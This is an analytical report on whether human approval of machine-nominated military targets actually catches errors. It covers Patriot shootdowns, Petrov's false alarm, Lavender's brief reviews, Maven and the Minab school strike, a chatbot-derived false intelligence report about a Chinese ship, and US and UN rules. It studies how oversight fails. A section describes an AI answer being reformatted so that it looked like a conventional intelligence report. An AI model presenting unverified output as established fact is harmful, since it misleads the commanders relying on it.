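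A pilot planning a flight would care more about the second figure, but it combines the machine's performance with the crew's. If a machine misclassifies one sortie in 10,000 and its crew approves half of those errors, the result is about one shootdown in 20,000 sorties. The rate is the same if the machine misclassifies one sortie in 1,000 and the crew approves only 5 percent of the errors. The 41,000 sorties may also include many that never came near a Patriot battery.

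Only the third figure is a wrong approval rate. The rate was 100 percent if the Tornado and the F/A-18 were the only friendly aircraft that Patriot nominated, 10 percent if there were 20 such nominations, and 1 percent if there were 200. Robert Riggs's description of spurious targets suggests that there were more than two, but he doesn't say how many. The number of wrong approvals is also doubtful. If the tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not know that the order would launch a missile, only one of the two shootdowns followed a decision to fire.

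### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Some correct refusals do become public, including a famous one by Stanislav Petrov. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons are probably thinking of someone like him. On September 26, 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defense Forces, was the duty officer at the command center for Oko, a satellite system for detecting nuclear attacks. Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false. RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*, which reproduces a Wikipedia article, attributes the alarm to sunlight on high clouds, in a rare alignment with the satellites' orbits.

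Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubt. The main one, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage, not five missiles. This was useful evidence because it came from his training, not the satellites. He also distrusted the system, which was new. RallyPoint adds that the warning had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast.

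Ground radar had detected nothing either. This was independent evidence, but it was weak at first because the radar could have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. It became much stronger once those minutes had passed. Petrov had several minutes to decide, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), and he recalled that 23 minutes passed before he knew he was right. In a 2013 interview he said that he had never been sure at the time.

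He was in a much better position than the crew that shot down the Tornado. They had about a minute at most to decide, no second sensor to wait for, and no reason to think a real attack would look different from what was on their screen.

The broad outline is well established, but the evidence for Petrov's reasons comes largely from what he recalled years later. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), for example, draws on a 1999 Washington Post article. Accounts also disagree about what Petrov did. In WGBH's version, he did not send the warning to his superiors and checked for a computer malfunction. In others, he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. He did not report an attack in either version, but the telephone call would have given his superiors a chance to overrule him.

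Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, and other people would have decided whether to retaliate. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, whom WGBH quotes, suggests that following the protocol could have led to nuclear war. Lewis is judging what Soviet leaders would have done with the warning, which nobody can infer from Petrov's conduct. A warning officer who expects others to check the evidence may reasonably pass it on even if it is weak, but an officer who releases a weapon can't count on a later check.

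One correct refusal doesn't show that an operator can tell real threats from false alarms, because the operator must also approve when approval is warranted. Petrov doubted the warning of five missiles mainly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He would have had the same reason for doubt if the United States had really launched five. Radar would eventually have shown that the attack was real, but perhaps too late for his superiors to use the warning.

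Petrov's case also shows how slowly refusals come to light. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 three weeks before the alarm. The world knew about the airliner within days, but the Post's article about Petrov appeared 16 years after the alarm.

### Other refusals on record

Air defense has a few partial records of crews doubting a target or not firing on it. Some of the crew of the Sides doubted that Flight 655 was a fighter. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Gettysburg targeted a third jet without firing. Both cases are public only because a ship shot down an aircraft on the same occasion and investigators reconstructed the surrounding events. They would not have given the same attention to a night when a crew doubted a track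 and no one fired.

In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Keating writes that military planes were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. How they discovered it is not public. A person may have questioned the AI's conclusion, or new information about the cargo may have arrived by chance, and only the first would be evidence that human review works. A boarding also allows more time for checks than a missile launch does.

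Documented refusals by drone crews are even harder to find. Militaries publish little about strikes they called off, and a crew may decline a target for many reasons, such as bad weather, nearby civilians or a shortage of missiles. Unless someone records the reason, an analyst cannot tell whether the crew rejected the machine's identification or accepted it and held fire for another reason.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

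So far, official accounts of friendly fire in the 2026 war do not show how the shots were authorized. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 US aircraft lost or damaged, including the three F-15Es that friendly fire destroyed over Kuwait, but does not identify who approved firing on them. Nobody has published a comparable list of friendly aircraft that crews tracked as hostile but did not fire on.

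The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage in which a Kuwaiti pilot appears to fire on one of the F-15Es from close enough to recognize it by eye. If the footage is genuine, a lack of available evidence would be a less convincing explanation than it was for the Tornado. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that Iranian pilots said on state television that their raid in two F-5 fighters caused the confusion, but they had an obvious interest in taking the credit.

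CENTCOM's finding on the F-16 lost on December 4 is preliminary, and a full investigation continues (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). It is also unknown whether a machine nominated the F-16 as a target and whether anyone had to approve the attack.

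### Hindsight and the nearest human

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an effect called hindsight bias. A board of inquiry knows that the aircraft was friendly, so every sign of that can look like a warning the crew ignored. Hawley objected on these grounds to the reprimand an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director.

Even perfect decision-making would leave such signs. In the nine-missile example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers both mistakes equally bad should approve 27 percent of the wrong nominations. In about two-fifths of those approvals, the reviewer's own evidence points slightly toward "friendly," but approval is still the better choice because most nominations are missiles. A board that examined only those shootdowns would conclude that the reviewer had overridden good evidence, because it would not see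 the real missiles that looked much the same.

Investigators can reduce the bias by showing other trained crews the recorded display, mixed in with recordings of tracks that turned out to be missiles, without telling them the outcomes. If most of these crews also approve the fatal shot, carelessness by the original crew probably doesn't explain it. However, the new crews may find it easier to refuse because a replay can't reproduce the fear of an incoming missile.

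Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who often had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Requiring authorization for an autonomous weapon could make it easier to blame the operator, since it guarantees that somebody approved the attack.

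The military cases only partly fit her argument. US investigators cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, and senior officers defended the captain of the Vincennes. But clearing a crew can also shield a system from scrutiny if the inquiry ends after finding that everyone followed the rules. Hawley's team, by contrast, looked beyond the operators to the people who had designed Patriot and trained its crews. Hawley also described how the job had gradually changed from operating Patriot to supervising its automation.

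Another reply is that people with authority over lethal force should accept responsibility even when their information is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so Ramos authorized them to fire. The fire wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

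His response is admirable, and he uses the episode to argue that humans should keep making lethal decisions. But taking responsibility did not help him identify the right target, and he acknowledges that an AI system that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. His case also differs from the ones that concern Elish, because he commanded the people who supplied much of his information, while a Patriot operator does not command the programmers who wrote the classification rules. Holding that operator solely responsible would leave those rules unchanged.

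Blame also affects later decisions. If a force punishes only mistaken launches, its crews have a reason to require stronger evidence before launching and to keep quiet about near misses, which the force would need to count.

### What a force would have to log

To measure discrimination, a force would have to record the following for every nomination, including those that never led to a shot:

- **The nomination itself.** The log has to include tracks that disappeared or that the machine reclassified before anyone responded. Otherwise the total is too low.
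- **The available evidence.** This means everything on the operator's display, the condition of IFF and data links, and the time left to decide.
- **The person's response.** An explicit refusal, a request for more information and a failure to respond are different events, even if none of them leads to a launch.
- **The control mode.** An engagement in automatic mode is not an approval, and an order to make launchers ready is not knowingly a decision to fire.
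- **What happened next.** A second unit may have fired at the same target, or the machine may have nominated it again.
- **What the target really was.** Someone who does not know what the operator decided should establish this, with equal effort for approved and refused nominations.

The last item is the hardest to establish. Flight records can often show whether a track was a friendly aircraft, even if nobody fired at it, but they can't show whether a person in a building was a fighter. If investigators examine every approved target closely but only a few refused ones, they will miss many wrong nominations that the crew refused, and the share of wrong nominations that the crew approved will look too high.

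Even with a complete log, it would take many wrong nominations to estimate precisely how often a crew approves them. If a crew approves 2 out of 20, the measured rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. With 20 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 6 to 15 percent. At the 4.1 wrong nominations per campaign assumed in the missile example, collecting 200 would take about 49 campaigns, so a force that wants the answer sooner has to plant wrong nominations in exercises.

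## Human approval of AI-generated target lists

Forces that choose their targets in advance are better placed to keep such a log than an air defense crew. They work from a list, the reviewer is not facing an incoming missile, and a building will usually still be there the next day. Refusing a planned target often only delays the strike, because the reviewer can ask for more intelligence and approve the target later. Exceptions include a commander who is about to move or a launcher that is about to fire. In most cases, detection theory implies that a reviewer of planned targets should demand more evidence than an air defense crew does.

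A long list of nominated targets can leave analysts too little time to check each one. An analyst with an eight-hour shift and 10 nominations has 48 minutes for each. With 1,000 nominations, the same analyst has about 29 seconds for each. Software that proposes targets faster than people can check them therefore puts analysts under time pressure even when the enemy's actions do not.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

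The best-known example comes from Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an AI system that the Israeli army used to pick out people to kill. According to +972 Magazine, the article relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with such systems.

Lavender was formally designed to mark every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as a potential bombing target. +972 Magazine reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The length of such a list depends on how closely a person must resemble a known militant before the system marks them. A looser cutoff adds junior militants, but also more people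 who only look like militants in the data.

The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone. In a passage Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds making sure each target was male before authorizing a bombing. Another source, identified as B., said verification took "just a few seconds," according to Common Dreams.

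Checking only that a target is male can catch a woman whom the system has marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. If 10 in every 100 wrongly marked people were women, an officer who made only this check would approve all the right nominations and 90 percent of the wrong ones. The check would discriminate only slightly between right and wrong nominations.

An opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) puts the error rate at about 10 percent, and Keating puts it at "as much as" 10 percent. This appears to be the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, which is the rate a reviewer needs to know. But the rate depends on who counts as a militant. Someone who once did paid work for Hamas might count as an error under one definition but not another.

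The army confirmed that its intelligence officers used AI but said that the output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This contradicts the officers' accounts less directly than it seems to, because the officers described how they used their authority to decide, while the army described who had it. An officer with full authority to refuse a target can still approve every man on the list.

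The testimony is good evidence that some officers checked targets very briefly, but weak evidence of how common this was across the army. The six officers were describing conduct that reflects badly on themselves, and their accounts of very short checks agree. But readers cannot verify what posts they held or how many targets each of them reviewed, and officers who objected to the practice may have been more willing to talk. The 20-second figure is one officer's account of a normal check, mostly in the early part of the war, and someone else may have examined the same target before or afterward. Nobody has published a log from which to calculate either approval rate.

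### The arithmetic of 1,000 nominations

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, as the reported error rate implies. At 20 seconds each, the review takes about 5.6 hours, so one officer could finish it in a single shift. The table uses illustrative approval rates to show what would happen to the people on the list, depending on how well reviewers tell correct nominations from wrong ones.

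| Right approval rate | Wrong approval rate | Right targets approved (of 900) | Wrong targets approved (of 100) | Share wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 90% | 900 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 98% | 50% | 882 | 50 | 5.4% |
| 98% | 20% | 882 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 98% | 5% | 882 | 5 | 0.6% |

The second row represents an officer who checks only that the target is male. The fourth row is close to what Fleck and Mitroff's observers achieved when tools were as rare as these errors, but evidence that a man is not a militant is much harder to see than a tool in plain view.

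These figures count nominations, not deaths. A strike on a home can also kill the target's family and neighbors, even when the nomination is correct. An army separately decides how many such deaths to accept, and even a perfect reviewer of nominations would not change that decision.

Longer reviews take much more staff time, but perhaps less than one might expect. At 10 minutes each, 1,000 nominations take about 167 person-hours, which is 161 more than at 20 seconds. If the extra time cut the wrong approval rate from 90 to 20 percent, it would prevent 70 wrong attacks, or one for every 2.3 additional person-hours. Reviewing all 37,000 people on Lavender's list for 10 minutes each would take about 6,200 person-hours, or 26 people working eight-hour shifts for a month. The army would have needed trained analysts with access to the raw intelligence, who are scarce in a war, and 10 minutes might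 not be enough to establish who someone is. Even so, the 20-second review appears to have been a choice about staffing and pace rather than a physical limit.

Approving everyone on such a list also implies a judgment about how bad mistakes are. Before any review, the odds that a nomination is right are 9 to 1. Under the rule from detection theory, approval without further evidence makes sense only if attacking someone wrongly listed is less than nine times as bad as failing to attack someone correctly listed. Someone who considers it 10 times as bad should refuse every nomination until a check has produced more evidence. In the Patriot example, by contrast, refusal could do enough harm to justify near-automatic approval. An army could reply that a militant it spares may later kill its soldiers, which is true of some people on the list but less plausible for the low-ranking ones.

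### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used targeting software on a larger scale in its war with Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System analyzes data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Anthropic's language model, Claude, ran alongside it to find points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

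The attack's pace of a thousand strikes in a day works out to one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Planners can prepare a target months before a war, and many people can review different targets at once. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, called the time operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small," but nobody has published how long a typical review lasted.

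The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab was among the places hit on the first day, February 28, 2026. US forces were attacking a neighboring Revolutionary Guard facility at the time. O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Hürriyet Daily News puts it at over 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at 175 or more.

As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so what is known about the cause comes from leaks. Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, but more than 120 days later the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

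Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

At first, this looked like an unnoticed error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human mistake. In July, however, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency," ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such warnings. According to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike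 on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*, the warnings reached senior military officials.

If this account is right, Minab differed from the failure that Lavender's critics describe, because software warned that the evidence was weak and people went ahead anyway. O'Connor notes that press reports citing US officials also blame over-reliance on AI, but that is the least documented explanation. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in that conclusion, though it is consistent with what CNN's sources described. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to disclose who approved the target, what they saw on the screen and whether that included the warning.

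Officials may have had an understandable reason to discount the warnings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 targets carried an alert about old data, and five of those 200 were no longer valid. Someone who dismissed every alert would be right 97.5 percent of the time, which leads to alarm fatigue. But checking each flagged target for half an hour would take 100 person-hours, or 20 for each invalid target found. The United States and Israel started this war, so they could have done these checks beforehand, unless a brief chance to strike Iran's leaders set the date.

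The military gave Maven a larger role after the strike. In March it made the system a "program of record," which gives it long-term status, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The commentary also notes that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after grave harm to civilians.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring, a false intelligence report based on a chatbot's answer nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), who broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to Schuler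 (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional product. Commanders had no obvious sign that a chatbot had supplied the central claim, so they had less reason to question it than if they had seen the chatbot's answer.

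Officials caught the error just before the planned operation, when they "dug deeper" into the report, according to CNN as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had produced the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. It is unclear why they looked again at that point. It may have been a routine check before any boarding or one person's suspicion, but only a routine check could be relied on next time.

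This is one of the few known cases in which people stopped an operation that rested on an AI's mistake. It shows that a late review can work when the reviewers have access to the source material and the target is a slow ship, but not how often such reviews succeed. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military had no standard guidelines for catching them.

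### Old data, short reviews and pressure for targets

Three separate problems run through these cases, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

A reviewer who relies on the same outdated database as the machine will repeat its mistake. In the Minab case, a planner could have spent an hour on the file and still found a military site. A recent satellite image or a current map of schools would have helped more than the extra time. Feldstein adds that when software does most of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can have outsized effects. A rule that treats old entries as current affects every target that depends on them, while one analyst's oversight may affect only one target.

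More review time helps only when reviewers have something useful to examine. The officials who investigated the Chinese ship had the source material and enough time to read it. Lavender's reviewers reportedly lacked the time to examine the source material and were not required to do so. Giving them 10 minutes each without changing that requirement might only have delayed the same approvals. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were swayed by random advice even though they had unlimited time.

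Pressure to produce targets can explain why people do not use the time or evidence they have. In a 2021 book, a writer using the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Abraham identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Someone who regards approval as a bottleneck will tend to judge it by its speed and to see an officer who refuses a target as part of the delay. Feldstein makes a similar criticism of the US campaign, in which he thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

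The same pressure can make the target list worse. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If a force keeps up its pace after striking the clearest targets, it has to accept less clear ones, and the share of wrong nominations rises. Reviewers used to approving nearly everything would need to become stricter just as the demand for targets grows.

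Staff cuts may have added to the problem on the American side. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analyzing the risks more deeply. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. They may be right, but some of them were defending their own work, and nobody can say whether the program would have identified this school.

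### Can software make review better?

The strongest evidence that software can help reviewers reject targets comes from Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform correctly warned that the intelligence needed checking. A person reviewing thousands of files might easily overlook the date on one of them, but a computer can take seconds to compare every date with a limit and check coordinates against a list of schools and hospitals. Unlike a nomination, which gives the reviewer a reason to approve a target, such checks give a reason to refuse it.

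Kogler's live-fire experiment supports this use of machines, since even the faulty aid prevented shots at many friendly targets. A database of protected sites would serve a similar purpose in planned targeting and have the same weakness, because a school missing from it may look safe to bomb.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged." He thought AI that copies existing procedures would only speed up such errors. Militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. If he is right, the poor results so far may reflect what militaries ordered rather than what the technology can do.

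Supporters also argue that automation frees people for harder judgments. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster. If software cut the time needed to assemble a target file from two hours to ten minutes, an analyst could spend some of the saved time checking it. But if the commander has the analyst use that time to process more targets, each target gets no more scrutiny than before.

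Evidence from real operations is limited and not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analyzed early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm, which increased after AI was introduced. The increase counts against the assumption that better tools automatically protect civilians, but it does not prove that AI was responsible, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed.

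Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that no one will check the results afterward, because an army that does not assess its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are helping. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has moved in the other direction. It cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The assistant might help a small staff get through more cases, but without the records it will be harder to find out which approved targets were wrong.

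## What laws and military rules require of the human

The law of war and a military's own regulations determine whether it has to keep such records, or even look closely at a target. Most of these rules cover who may decide on an attack and what the weapon must let that person do, but few cover how well the person decides. Someone who approves every nominated target can therefore often comply with them.

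### The duty to verify a target

The law of war comes closest to forbidding rubber-stamping. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. An officer who had an hour and the raw intelligence to check a target, but approved it after a glance, would struggle to meet the verification requirement.

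The word "feasible" limits the duty. A Patriot crew with ten seconds and no data link can verify almost nothing, so it might approve everything and still comply. An army that gives one analyst 1,000 names also makes careful checks infeasible, but by choice. Lawyers could argue that the commanders who chose this breached the duty themselves, since it applies to planners too. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

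### From "positive human control" to "appropriate levels of human judgment"

A military can make the general duty more specific in its own rules. The US once required "positive human control," a phrase that Hawley says was never clearly defined. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, according to Hawley, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not mean to fire. If so, a lawyer could argue that the shootdown was under positive human control because a human order came first, or that it was not because no human had decided to fire.

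Since 2012, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* has required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department kept that wording in 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity. The phrase still has no formal definition, according to Just Security. In 2016, US diplomats defended the vagueness as deliberate, saying that the right level of judgment depends on a weapon's setting.

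The main requirement applies to the weapon's design. If a careful operator could use the display to spot a wrong target nomination and refuse it, the weapon can meet this requirement even if its actual operators never refuse a nomination.

Other parts of the Department of Defense directive do apply to people. Operators must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, so an operator who approves everything without looking would probably violate the directive. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. Displays must give clear feedback on the system's status. That would have helped the Gettysburg's watch team, who did not know their IFF was failing.

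The military services do not have to measure how often operators approve targets that the system nominated wrongly. A training certificate is a poor substitute for that measurement, since Patriot crews scored well in drills before the 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

### Why an approval step can reduce scrutiny

The directive's strictest check is a senior review, in which three top officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, they must verify that the displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to testing whether the authorization step works.

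Weapons that can attack only targets an operator has selected do not need this review. Nor do operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. These weapons still need realistic testing and trained operators. But requiring a human's approval exempts a weapon from review by senior officials, so they do not have to check whether that human can exercise judgment.

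The exemption makes sense if operators tell right nominations from wrong ones. If they approve everything, the system behaves much like an autonomous weapon that never went through the review.

The directive's definitions create a similar problem. The directive aims to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements," meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The Tornado shootdown fits this definition, because the crew meant to hit a missile. An attack on a civilian whom software wrongly listed as a militant may not, because the officer who approved the name intended to attack that person.

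The directive also lets an operator approve a semi-autonomous weapon's attack on a "specific target group," such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a single target. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the group. If it may, one approval covers a series of identifications that no person has seen.

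The directive may not cover targeting software, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the AI-enabled kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That change would put the software that builds target lists under the same rules as missiles.

### The 2026 revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities," but it does not mention human judgment. A weapon that fires only at targets an authorized officer has approved respects the chain of command, even if the officer approves them without reading anything. It is unclear whether the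 Pentagon met the September 3 deadline.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if a rapid update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop." The 2023 text does not support that, because it sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

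Congress has considered putting the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a defense bill the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment." This is stricter than the directive's main requirement that weapons allow such judgment, because personnel would have to exercise it. But NOTUS notes that the bill does not define such judgment, so the department could still treat a quick approval as enough.

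Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon and co-wrote the nine-country survey on aircraft identification, told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive did not worry him much. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is a reason to expect fewer wrong nominations, but it doesn't show that operators will catch the rest. He also thought Congress could help by writing the human role into law.

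American allies have their own formulas for what the human must do. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, identifies three among Australia's coalition partners and treats them as based on the same body of law. It offers five draft procedures for individual units because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

### The UN expert group's report

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2023, its members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair circulated successive drafts. By September 2026, more than 70 states considered them a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's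 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Human control was among the hardest subjects for the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes debate, two years into the group's mandate, over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant.

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a set of weapons and other components that together can find, choose and fatally attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system." Pressing an approval button is an intervention, so a weapon that cannot fire until an operator presses one seems to fall outside the description, even if the operator presses it carelessly.

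Aurel Sari describes two other features that broaden the description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description depends on what a system can do, so it could cover a weapon with both an automatic mode and a mode that requires approval, even while the crew is using the approval mode. It also omits earlier wording that required the components to be "functionally integrated." Sensors and analysis software that only supply data to a weapon might therefore count as parts of it, and Sari thinks governments might then have to review their legality. It is unclear whether the experts intended this.

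The journalist Magnus Løvold calls the final text heavily watered down from the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that it did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The text imposes no duties, because it only lists elements that states might later turn into rules.

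### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the draft that preceded the final report, urged states to keep the draft's requirement for human judgment and control. The draft included specific measures for putting that requirement into practice, and the ICRC said this level of detail "must not be lost." The ICRC also wanted to keep the requirement for tests in realistic and varied conditions.

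The ICRC proposed two additions that depend much less on an operator's judgment. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target before the strike than a civilian bus that is a target only while it carries troops.

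Both proposals would reduce the number of wrong targets instead of relying on someone to catch them, which helps when operators have little time or evidence. But a restriction to military objects would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer classified it as a missile, which is military by nature. Both proposals also cover only autonomous weapons, so an army could probably avoid them by having an officer approve each target. A list of people like Lavender's, with a quick human check of every name, might escape the ban this way.

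### The November 2026 conference

Member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

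The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. In the last hours, supporters of a treaty gave up several phrases. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

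States agreed that the expert group would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished, and either Russia or the United States could then block a binding one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward." The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, concluded that they would have to pursue it elsewhere.

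The dispute over the word "negotiate" was about whether rules would be legally binding. Even a binding treaty might not make operators discriminate if it required only human approval.

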